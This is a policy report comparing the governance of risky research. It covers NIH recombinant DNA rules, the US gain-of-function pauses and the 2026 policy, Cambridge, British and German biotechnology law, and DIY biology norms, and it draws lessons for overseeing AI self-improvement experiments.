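The simplest explanation is that NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research, so few academics could work in the field without it. By contrast, the federal government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation for most of the period from 1974 to 1997, and the work moved to private centres funded by patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the refusal had deprived the government of its most direct means of influencing the field. A funding condition applies only while the funding lasts, and a government that stops paying for work it dislikes may no longer know what researchers are doing.

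Scientists observed the moratorium before NIH had attached any conditions to its funding, so money wasn't the only reason they complied. It probably helped that the rules came from the people who would have to follow them. Thomas, the Harvard researcher, sat on the NIH committee that developed the guidelines and thought the dangers "imaginary". He complained about the rules in public and misled Harvard's biosafety committee to speed up approval of his laboratory. Yet no laboratory member whom investigators interviewed said that he had broken the guidelines.

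The biochemist Erwin Chargaff pointed out that NIH had a conflict of interest, because it was both promoting the research and policing it. Fredrickson opened the advisory committee's meetings to the public, and in 1978 the health secretary had lay members added, but neither step made NIH independent of the field it funded. An outside regulator might have investigated UCSF more thoroughly, but scientists might also have cooperated with it less.

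Scientists also had to worry about Congress. Fredrickson could tell anyone who disliked NIH's rules that the alternative was a statute. He was lucky that the UCSF violation, which took place in the spring of 1977 when legislation seemed certain, became public only in the autumn. Cook-Deegan thinks earlier disclosure might have led to a much stricter system.

Finally, NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in. Cook-Deegan believes that scientists would have broken them more often if NIH had made them more burdensome or kept them after the science had stopped supporting them. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because even the existing delays were enough to tempt a laboratory that wanted to be first. Laboratories were working around the clock to clone the insulin gene, while NIH's advisory committee met four times a year.

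If success means that no disaster happened, the guidelines look successful only because recombinant DNA proved fairly safe. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of this research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen, but the result might have been the same without guidelines. NIH called the hazards speculative in 1976.

The objection is weaker on the separate question of compliance. Scientists accepted the moratorium and the first guidelines when they did not know how large the hazard was. As they became less worried, they had less reason to put up with the rules, and the rewards for getting ahead were growing, but most seem to have complied anyway.

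But the small hazard did help in two ways. It let NIH relax the rules before people lost patience with them. If the early experiments had gone badly, NIH would have had to tighten the rules as the work became more commercially valuable, and nobody knows whether scientists would have accepted that. The small hazard also made the violations in the rat insulin work harmless. Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". If a single violation could cause a catastrophe, a system that most people obey and that finds the others through gossip would not be good enough.

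The rule most worth copying for AI self-improvement work is that one grant binds the whole institution. Fu and colleagues' $150 search needed no grant, but a university that had accepted such a condition would have to review it anyway. The rule's reach would therefore depend less on the share of AI projects with federal grants than on the share of academic AI researchers whose university takes any federal money or publicly provided computing for AI. In the United States that share is presumably high, since research universities generally depend on federal grants. The threat of losing funds would probably be weaker than NIH's, though, because AI researchers can also get money, computing and jobs from companies. The words "conducted at" would also cause trouble, because gene splicing needs a laboratory, which usually belongs to the university, whereas a professor can run a coding agent from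 her kitchen on a company's servers. The condition would have to cover employees' work wherever they do it. Universities also have no existing committee with a federal duty to review an agent that rewrites its own code, since biosafety committees review biological work and human-subjects boards protect research participants. NIH's draft would let a university give its biosafety committee extra duties, but NIH wants members who understand biological safety and containment, so the committee would also need members who understand machine learning.

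## Pausing a line of research and restarting it: gain-of-function

The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 lasted about seven months. The US government has since paused funding for gain-of-function research twice, both times for much longer. The first pause ran from October 2014 to December 2017. The second began in May 2025 and was apparently still in force in late November 2026.

### The first pause, 2014 to 2017

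The dispute began in 2011 over H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two teams with NIH money, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve this ability in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape by accident or that somebody would misuse the published results. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting a year.

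In 2014, a series of accidents occurred at US government laboratories, though the Congressional Research Service notes that they were unrelated to gain-of-function research. That October, after the accidents, the White House withheld new money from experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had money for such experiments to pause their work voluntarily. Research on natural strains could generally continue, and an agency could exempt a project it considered urgent for public health or national security.

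NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying the projects it thought the pause covered. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The two figures may differ because a single letter could cover more than one project. Some of the MERS projects adapted the virus to infect mice so that researchers could test treatments on them. This gives the virus a new property, but it wasn't what most critics were worried about.

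The pause ended in two steps. In January 2017 the White House described the kind of review an agency would need before it could fund such work again. In December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published a framework for its own reviews, and NIH lifted the pause. Under this framework, NIH referred a proposal to an HHS committee if it expected the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a virus that could cause a pandemic. The committee, drawn from across the department, checked the proposal against a list of criteria, including that no safer method could answer the same question. No other agency published its own review process.

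Only about three projects are publicly known to have gone through the committee in its first five years, and two of those were Kawaoka's and Fouchier's flu experiments, which it approved in 2018. The committee saw only what NIH sent it, and NIH decided, for example, that the Wuhan bat coronavirus study fell outside the framework. HHS never disclosed how many researchers withdrew a proposal after NIH had referred it, and its web page listing approved projects is no longer active. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the number is low because few experiments were dangerous enough to qualify or because NIH read the rules narrowly.

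### The second pause, from May 2025

A stricter policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also required the office to prepare guidance for agencies on suspending "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

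NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 7 May, told all grant holders to look for such research in their own work and to "identify safe actions to halt" it. NIH also stopped accepting applications for new projects of this kind and withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy. By 9 May no other agency had told institutions what to do.

A second NIH notice followed on 18 June. According to the University of Maine, which quotes the notice for its researchers, NIH would end support for projects run by foreign institutions in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other projects that met the definition, including unfunded collaborations. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that researchers had until 30 June to report any project that NIH had not already identified.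 By July the Department of Agriculture also required reports, according to COGR (2025), an association of research universities.

The second pause covered much more than the first. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, while the 2025 order applied to any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease. NIH does not seem to have published the number of projects it suspended. According to press reports in July 2025, it suspended dozens, including some on tuberculosis.

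The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025. The government dated it 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July, more than ten months late.

Even then the suspended projects could not restart. The 2025 order had suspended them at least until the new policy was complete. The new policy extends the suspension until agencies have issued guidance on carrying out the policy and a new federal body exists to review proposals. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice released the same day, confirmed that the projects the agency had flagged would stay paused.

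### How the July 2026 policy works

The policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and sets up a review for projects that might qualify as such. A project goes through these steps:

1. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher decides whether the proposed work meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the university certifies that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.
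2. If the answer is "possibly", the researcher and the university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. This entity is a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan has to include any changes to the experiments needed to keep them out of the banned category.
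4. A single federal review body, serving all the agencies, recommends whether to fund the project. It should take no more than 90 days where practicable, or 30 for urgent cases. The agency makes the final decision.
5. Once the work is under way, the university's committee checks it at least annually. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher has to stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

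This fixes two weaknesses of the 2017 framework, since one body now serves every agency and must publish an annual report on its recommendations. The U.S. government calls it an "independent third-party review body", which overstates its independence, because the funding agencies set it up and federal officials sit on it along with outside experts.

Most proposals will never reach this body, because the researcher will attest that the work is harmless. The body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but it could comply without auditing any.

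Heavy penalties make up for some of this. A researcher who files a false attestation, or fails to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous, can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole university, which then faces the same penalties. Award terms will also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times what a false claim cost it.

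Researchers who admit that a project might fall under the policy face months of extra paperwork and possibly a refusal, while those who deny it face no penalty unless somebody checks. A dishonest researcher might risk the denial, but an honest one who isn't sure will probably be tempted to study something else. The policy could therefore discourage more research than it prohibits, and the review body's annual reports will not include the projects that researchers decided not to propose.

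Much of this machinery did not exist when the policy came out. The main deadlines, counted from 20 July, are as follows.

| Step | Due | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies set up the single review body (90 days) | 18 October 2026 | No apparent public announcement |
| Agencies issue guidance to institutions (120 days) | 17 November 2026 | Apparently missed by NIH |
| Officials list the countries, institutions and people of concern (120 days) | 17 November 2026 | Unclear |
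| Universities set up review entities, and agencies add the new terms to awards (180 days) | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

The evidence on NIH's guidance is indirect. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, included NIH notices from as late as 16 November. About a week later, it still listed the July policy under future changes, with advice that institutions keep watching for guidance, and included no NIH notice putting the policy into effect. NIH could argue that it was not late, because another part of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue their guidance, and counting 120 days from the release on 28 July would move the deadline to 25 November. Whichever date applies, a laboratory that NIH had suspended in June 2025 had been waiting for about 17 months.

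### What happened to the research

Nobody seems to have measured how much research either pause delayed, ended or displaced, and there is no public count of abandoned projects. Kawaoka and Fouchier waited more than three years for approval to resume their flu experiments. Seventeen months is about a third of a typical NIH grant, and a doctoral student whose project stops for that long will probably have to find another project.

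The Congressional Research Service says such pauses could push research abroad or into the private sector, as people often claim, but gives no case of this happening. It cites an estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. Private labs could therefore take on some of the paused work, though the estimate doesn't show that any moved there. The Service also suggests that researchers might manipulate the definition to keep their work outside the policy, which would be harder to detect than a move to another country.

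The first pause did reach one prominent foreign laboratory, Fouchier's, because NIH was paying for its work. The July 2026 policy bars funding for some foreign research altogether, which gives up this kind of influence, because a laboratory that gets no American money doesn't have to follow American funding conditions.

A dispute at Boston University in October 2022 showed how hard it can be to determine who is funding an experiment. Researchers there reported that they had combined the original strain of the COVID-19 virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant (the part that attaches to cells). The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all of them. As in the Wuhan case, whether the virus had gained a function depended on which strain it was compared with.

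An NIH official said that her institute had learned of the experiments from the press and would have wanted to discuss them beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and so had no duty to tell NIH. But the researchers had acknowledged NIH grants in their paper. The university said this money had helped develop tools and methods that the laboratory also used for other work.

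Both accounts could be true. A laboratory's projects share equipment, staff and techniques, so no one can really say that a grant supported one experiment and not another. The recombinant DNA guidelines avoid this problem by covering the whole institution. The July 2026 policy only partly avoids it. Universities with federal life sciences money have to look for research that meets the policy's definition, whoever funds it, and report it annually, but the ban covers only federal money. If the Boston dispute happened again, the university would have to decide whether the experiment met the definition and, if so, report it.

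### Do the rules weaken pandemic preparedness?

Critics of the policy say it does. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy defines categories of research broadly, and that closing them "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invest in safer facilities and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

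Supporters of the research argue that because viruses keep changing, it helps to know which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread between people. Researchers can then look for those mutations in wild strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile. Supporters also argue that other methods can only suggest that a natural virus is capable of becoming pandemic, while an experiment of this kind can prove it.

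Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's current director, starts from the opposite principle, that some research is "too risky to pursue" (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The essayist Wain-Hobson answers the critics more directly in *Headwinds and harm*. He thinks they confuse ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, which the policy targets. He says studying existing viruses is essential, and gives the example of an Andes hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, where scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that the virus spreads between people only with difficulty. But he asks for a single case in which making a virus more dangerous helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

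This is a good challenge, and the critics' best answer seems to fall short of it. The research may inform the choice of vaccines to stockpile, but that is a weaker claim than having produced a vaccine. Still, few such experiments have been done, so the lack of a success does not prove much. Estimates of the risk are no firmer. No single agency collects reports of all laboratory accidents, so nobody can say with much confidence how often an enhanced virus would escape.

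Wain-Hobson's distinction also works only if officials can apply it. A rule that stopped only experiments like the 2011 flu work would probably do little harm to preparedness. But the 2025 pause apparently stopped tuberculosis studies too, and ASM complains that the categories are broad. The two sides may disagree more about how many other experiments the government will stop than about the most dangerous ones.

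### What a pause needs before it starts

Both pauses began before the government had built a system to replace them, but the first was better prepared. Its terms named the viruses covered, described the results that caused concern, and gave agencies a procedure for making exceptions, which NIH had to use for ten projects.

In 2025 the government ordered a stop to dangerous gain-of-function research before it provided the details. Researchers had two weeks to report their own projects under an executive order that the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* describes as "fairly broad in its wording". The university told its researchers that there was no clear guidance on how to show that a project fell outside the definition, and suggested asking the official in charge of the grant.

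People were still proposing how to draw the line in September 2026, sixteen months after the pause began. That month, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* urged agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, prefers case-by-case oversight of the grey areas, because no list could cover everything researchers might do. He may be right about a permanent system, but during a pause someone has to decide each case quickly, and nobody has that job until the review body exists.

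Neither gain-of-function pause had a good test for when it should end. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work could assess the hazards, agree on safeguards and resume it. The gain-of-function researchers had to wait for the government to finish writing policy, and nothing they did or discovered could end the pause. The officials who write the policy lose very little by delaying. During the second pause, the condition for ending it also changed, from completing a new policy to completing guidance and setting up a review body.

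A drafter could address some of this by setting an end date, after which the pause lapses unless officials renew it and publish their reasons. But a missed deadline might then allow a dangerous experiment to resume. The drafter could instead keep the ban on a short list of the most dangerous experiments and let everything else resume after a fixed period under local review. Either way, the pause should start with a definition that researchers can apply to their own work, an office that can clear a project within weeks, and a condition for ending the pause that does not depend only on the government finishing its paperwork.

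Even a well-drafted funding pause would do little to stop AI research whose experiments are cheap. Virologists depend on the government for more than salaries, because work with dangerous viruses needs expensive containment laboratories. In 2020, only eight American institutions with laboratories of the highest containment level were registered to handle the most closely regulated agents. By comparison, Fu and colleagues' AI agent improved itself for $150, and autoresearch needs one graphics card. A pause could slow university groups that need grants to pay their staff or rent many chips, and some academics would probably stop out of respect for the request. Others would pay for the work themselves and might stop telling funders about it. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall about thirtyfold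 during a pause as long as the first gain-of-function pause. By the end, hobbyists could afford some experiments that had required a large grant at the start. A funding pause might allow a few months to write better rules if most of the relevant work still depended on public money, but it could not hold back cheap research for years.

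## Reaching people who take no public money: ordinances and statutes

A biologist who pays for her own experiments, at an institution that takes no federal money, can ignore every funding condition described so far. The U.S. government acknowledges this in a footnote to its July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, saying that stopping dangerous research of this kind nationwide would take "additional statutory action". For now, it has only "strongly encouraged" unfunded institutions to set up equivalent oversight and warned that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money and contracts later. The warning gives some reason to comply to a company that may want federal money, but none to a person who will never apply for it.

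The May 2025 executive order had also required officials to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" research done without federal money. The law firm Lathrop GPM calculated the deadline as 1 November 2025. The July policy, issued more than eight months after that date, left the matter for a working group to explore.

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that the United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the select agent programme, which controls who may possess, use or transfer the dangerous agents and toxins on its list. It does not cover work with unlisted organisms.

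A city in Massachusetts and two European countries have rules that apply whoever pays.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work. After two crowded hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered experiments that NIH assigned to P3 and P4, the two highest of its four levels of physical containment.

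The council also set up a review board of residents, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, an urban development scholar and a physician. None of them had experience in biology research, Cambridge Day reports, and they worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines and some extra local rules.

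The council adopted their proposals on 7 February 1977. After his proposal for a complete ban failed, Mayor Alfred Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit to show he still opposed the research. Councillor Barbara Ackerman said the city couldn't stop the work, because scientists shut out of their labs would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

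The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the NIH guidelines into law for every recombinant DNA experiment in the city. It also added several duties:

- Institutions had to write a manual of procedures, train all laboratory staff and submit the manual to a new city committee.
- Each institution's own biosafety committee needed a community member approved by the city's health policy board.
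- Experiments at P3 had to use bacteria that NIH had certified as unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The city banned anything more hazardous.
- Institutions had to test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to find out whether any were living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.
- The city committee reviewed every proposal and visited laboratories.

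A violation carried a fine of $200 a day (roughly $1,000 in today's money), and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. Harvard could easily have paid the fine, so closure was the more serious threat.

The largest burden on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was probably the wait, which The Economist's *One city's concern* put at seven months. The city later scrutinized companies more closely. In November 1980 the council asked the review board to study commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA, according to *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980). The council extended the ordinance to large-scale work in 1981. Firms and institutions doing such work had to pay for a professional enforcement staff, accept annual inspections, check their employees' health and warn the city before riskier research. Harvard had to pay a share of the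 review costs. One councillor asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

The rules did not drive the industry away. Biogen, the company the council mainly had in mind, said it would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines, and Cambridge later had a biotechnology boom. It probably helped that the ordinance adopted NIH's amendments as they came out, so most local rules could loosen along with the federal ones. But the city's own committee had to approve any experiment that NIH moved to a lower level of containment. That committee still exists under a slightly different name, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022).

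The Cambridge ordinance covers all experiments in the city, but it is hard to apply to amateurs because it gives most of the duties to institutions, and a person working at home has no biosafety committee. The neighboring Town of Arlington deals with this by defining an institution to include "any single individual". Read literally, that might oblige someone working alone to set up a committee to review her own work.

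### Britain and Germany

British law covered amateurs before DIY biology existed. The *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 1992* banned genetic modification outside controlled conditions and extended safety duties to anyone who was neither an employer nor an employee. The current version, *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014*, treats such a person as self-employed.

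Suppose an amateur wants to put a harmless gene into laboratory bacteria. She has to take these steps, most of which appear in HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator):

1. She assesses the risks to people and the environment, which puts the work in one of four classes. Hers is class 1, meaning no risk or a negligible one.
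2. She notifies HSE of the premises and pays £538.
3. HSE acknowledges the notice within ten days, and she can start.
4. She keeps the organisms contained, and tells HSE about any accidental release that endangers people or the environment.

Further class 1 projects at the same address need no new notice, so a community lab can spread one fee across all its members. Riskier work costs more and takes longer to start. According to HSE's *Do I need to pay a fee?*, a first class 2 project costs £1,074 and normally has to wait 45 days. Class 3 and 4 projects cost up to £1,341 and need HSE's consent, which can take 90 days. Users must keep HSE up to date on who is responsible for supervision and safety and on their genetic modification safety committee, a requirement poorly suited to somebody working alone. Breaking the regulations is a crime under the Health and Safety at Work Act, punishable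 by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

In practice, HSE mostly leaves amateurs alone. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Britain, Germany and Canada between 2020 and 2022. Most of the British ones said no regulator had ever contacted them. According to HSE's *How do I notify?*, notifying HSE does not necessarily lead to an inspection. HSE keeps a public register of notifications and gathers intelligence on DIY biology from academics and other outsiders.

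Germany is stricter. Its Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 allows genetic modification only in an approved type of facility. The operator must notify the state authorities of a facility at the lowest of four safety levels, register one at the second, and get a licence for one at the top two. The Wilson Center's *Community Ethics for DIYBio's Survival* oversimplifies this by describing European labs as needing a licence for genetic modification. The operator must also appoint a project leader and a biosafety officer with suitable qualifications. Anyone who modifies bacteria in a kitchen risks a fine of up to €50,000. Running a high-risk facility without a licence, or releasing modified organisms without permission, can lead to three years in prison.

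*Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) reports that most German community labs respond by avoiding genetic modification altogether. Several interviewees didn't mind, because their projects on mushrooms or farming had no use for it. But one organiser complained that anybody who opens a laboratory soon faces "thousands of regulatory requirements", and that meeting them costs too much. Others wanted to talk to a regulator but didn't know which one. The law has therefore stopped a good deal of harmless work, though nobody knows how much dangerous work it has prevented.

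### Did notification shrink British DIY biology?

Some British DIY biologists think activity peaked around 2016 and 2017. Labs in Manchester and Nottingham have since stopped doing biology, and by 2022 only two community labs, in London and Cambridge, had registered for genetic modification. Some biosecurity writers link this decline to HSE's notification rules.

The timing doesn't fit very well. Amateurs had been under these duties since the 1990s, including the years after 2011 when British community labs were multiplying. The last major revision took effect in October 2014, at least a year before the peak, and was supposed to make the rules more proportionate (HSE, *What's new about the 2014 regulations?*). HSE expected it to save businesses about £110,000 a year and identified no effect on voluntary bodies (*Consolidation of the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations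 2000*). The fee for notifying premises didn't jump either. It was £472 in 2012 (*The Health and Safety (Fees) Regulations 2012*), rose to £491 in 2016, and has gone up by about 10% since then, much less than prices in general.

The organisers gave Eireiner other reasons: high rents, a lack of funding, overworked volunteers and the loss of members during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some thought the craze had passed. The Manchester lab closed because its organisers found opportunities outside biology. Canada, where the rules are looser and regulators friendlier, also lost community labs. Montreal's lab closed its premises in 2022, and Toronto's group seems to have gone dormant.

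One British organiser said that no policy had been a barrier to the lab, but also that the barriers to genetic modification were "very, very, very high". Both statements can be true, because an established lab with a registration can work within the rules, while a beginner who would have started at home never starts.

The interviews were most likely to miss that beginner. Eireiner spoke to only seven people in Britain, found them mainly through events, community labs and referrals, and warns that people working at home may be underrepresented. She also did the interviews during the pandemic, when people were worried about rent and lost members. The 2016–2017 peak is based on recollection, as nobody seems to have published a yearly count of labs.

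The evidence therefore can't show whether the rules caused the decline. Testing that would require each lab's opening and closing dates and a record of which labs did genetic modification. If the rules were to blame, those labs should have closed faster than the others. My best reading of the existing evidence is that notification kept the movement small throughout but did not cause the decline. The same amount of paperwork may still have become harder to manage once labs had fewer volunteers.

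### American bans on gain-of-function research

Florida went furthest in May 2023, when its governor signed what he called the first state ban on gain-of-function research. Field (2023) quotes the law as covering "any research that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". That wording does not depend on who funds the research. The ban apparently remains in force.

Bills in other states have mostly targeted universities. A 2023 Wisconsin bill would have banned such research on potentially pandemic pathogens at public colleges and universities, including the one where Kawaoka works (Wisconsin Watch (2023)). The Wisconsin Legislature's *AB413* would have withheld the following year's state funds from any technical college that a court found in violation.

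In Texas, Senator Bob Hall first proposed a ban on gain-of-function research at universities and other bodies that receive public money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas bill would ban taxpayer funding for gain-of-function research*. His later bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1488*, covered research anywhere in the state. According to LegiPlex (2025), a site that tracks legislation, its penalties for failing to meet reporting requirements were $50,000 to $100,000, with a loss of state funds for universities. Neither the Wisconsin bill nor the 2025 Texas bill appears to have become law.

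Congress had not filled the gap by late 2026 either, and no pending federal bill clearly covers private experiments. The best-known proposal, Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, would create an independent board to review risky research, but only when that research is federally funded.

### What each law costs and catches

| Law | Who it reaches | What a harmless user has to do | Enforcement record |
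| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge ordinance | Everyone in the city, though most duties assume an institution | Follow the NIH guidelines, write a manual and get the city committee's review | Site visits, with annual inspection of large-scale work; no well-known fine or closure |
| British regulations | Anyone who modifies organisms | Assess the risk, notify HSE and pay £538 | Public register and few visits to amateurs; no well-known prosecution of one |
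| German act | Anyone who modifies organisms | Run a compliant facility with qualified staff | Most community labs avoid the work |
| Florida ban | Anyone doing research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Nothing | No well-known case |

Florida's ban burdens harmless users the least, since a person making glowing yeast can ignore it. But it gives the state no list of laboratories to check, so officials would probably learn of a violation only from a publication, an accident or an informer. British notification burdens every user, but it lets HSE know where law-abiding users work. A dangerous amateur is unlikely to send in the form, but failing to send it is an offence that officials can prove without showing that the experiment was dangerous.

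The lack of well-known punishments is hard to interpret. Amateurs may be complying, doing nothing that the laws cover, or escaping notice. Cambridge had the strongest system of checks, but it was monitoring a few large institutions, and its authority ended at the border with Belmont.

The duty to name a responsible person would transfer most easily to AI self-improvement work on a laptop, because whoever starts an agent can answer for what it does. Registering a place would achieve much less. British law registers premises because the organisms have to stay there, whereas an agent's code can move to another machine in seconds and its language model may run on a company's servers, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Registering the project, or the account that pays for the computing, would work better. Inspection would be the hardest to transfer. Inspectors can look at a biology lab's freezers,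 waste and containment equipment, but on a laptop they would have to read the owner's private files, and the owner could have deleted the relevant ones or run the experiment on another computer.

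## Relying on a community's own norms: DIY biology

In most of the United States, no law stops an amateur from putting a harmless gene into bacteria in her kitchen. American DIY biologists have relied mainly on norms they wrote themselves, with help from biosafety professionals and the FBI.

### Who the amateurs are

The movement took shape in 2008, when Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started the website DIYbio.org in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both had professional ties to bioengineering. Bobe worked for a Harvard bioengineer, and Cowell worked for iGEM, a competition in which student teams engineer living cells. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) describes early meetings in bars, where people extracted DNA from strawberries.

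Community labs, which charge members a monthly fee to use shared equipment, soon followed. Three of the first opened in 2010, in Copenhagen, New York and California, according to the book chapter *Biohacking*. By 2013 there were at least 14 in Europe and North America. In September 2020 DIYbio.org listed 109 groups worldwide, but a group need not have a lab, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the number of labs grew. Nobody seems to have published a count of labs since, and the closures in Britain and Canada suggest the number may have fallen.

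Grushkin and colleagues ran the first large survey of the movement online in early 2013. It drew 359 replies, 82% of them from the United States. About 19% of respondents had a doctorate or a professional degree such as an MD. About 46% worked in a community lab, 35% in a hackerspace (a shared workshop, usually for electronics), 28% in a university, company or government laboratory, and 26% at home. Many used more than one place. Only 8%, or 23 people, worked exclusively at home.

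Their abilities were fairly basic. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. Of 210 people who answered a question about biosafety levels, 12 had worked above the lowest level. Most of those 12 had used human cell lines, which do not cause disease themselves but can carry viruses that do.

Eireiner (2025) published data in *DIY Biology* from a second survey, which she ran in 2021. 154 people started the survey and 124 finished it. She reports in her interview study that 92% had some college education, and 76% had a natural science degree or were studying for one. Many of these "amateurs" are therefore trained biologists working outside an institution.

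Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people who want to avoid attention don't usually fill in questionnaires. Eireiner does not claim that her sample is representative. Grushkin and colleagues knew the movement well but had reasons to present it favourably. Grushkin co-founded Genspace, the New York lab, and Kuiken worked at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that was helping DIYbio.org develop its norms.

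### From three words to a handbook

Those norms began with two meetings in 2011. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. Each meeting drafted a code, and the *DIYbio Code of Ethics* reproduces both. The North American code has seven principles: open access, transparency, education, safety, respect for the environment, peaceful purposes and tinkering. The European code has ten, including accountability and modesty ("Know you don't know everything").

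Both codes address safety with the same three words, "Adopt safe practices." Neither specifies which practices are safe, bans any particular experiment or sets a penalty. Nobody has formally revised either code since.

The community labs had to supply the details. Most ban work on animals and allow only organisms that do not cause disease. At Genspace, the directors assess every new member and project, and consult a committee of professors and biosafety officers when they lack the expertise. In most labs, the directors must approve materials before anyone buys them, brings them in or takes them out.

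BioCurious, in California, requires safety training for everyone who does laboratory work, whatever their qualifications. Anyone who wants to use an organism that isn't on its approved list must ask its safety committee, which can approve, change or reject the experiment (*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*). The committee resembles a university's institutional biosafety committee, except that a member who ignores its decision risks losing a place to work instead of a grant.

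People working at home needed another source of advice. In January 2013 DIYbio.org launched Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service that let amateurs ask biosafety professionals questions. It ran for several years, according to DIYbio.org's *Safety* page. Amateurs did not have to use the service or follow its advice.

More detailed guidance came later. In 2019 Kuiken and Grushkin held a three-day biosafety "boot camp" with ABSA, the largest international association of biosafety professionals. They and several others published a 250-page handbook for community labs in October 2020, nine years after the codes. Much of this work depended on outside money, including a grant for the boot camp from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

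Student teams at iGEM follow stricter rules. The competition publishes a list of organisms and genetic parts that teams may use freely, and teams generally need permission to use anything else. Teams may not release modified organisms outside the laboratory, and iGEM can disqualify those that break its rules. This works because students want to compete and win medals, but iGEM loses that influence after the competition, which matters if students keep the skills. *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology* relays a concern that projects as sophisticated as iGEM's could one day lead to an accident or deliberate misuse by an amateur.

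### An attempt at a global safety board

The best-documented test of the norms came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when amateurs around the world gathered on the online platform Just One Giant Lab (JOGL). Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023) analysed about 1,300 pages of material, mostly public messages, and interviewed 31 people for *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*.

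Anyone could propose a project on JOGL. Early on, some members discussed collecting swabs, which could have brought the virus into their labs, and others quickly raised the alarm. On 11 March 2020 JOGL's chief executive, Thomas Landrain, proposed a biosafety board. By early April its ten members had published 15 pages of guidelines, telling people not to test anything on humans or animals without the relevant approval.

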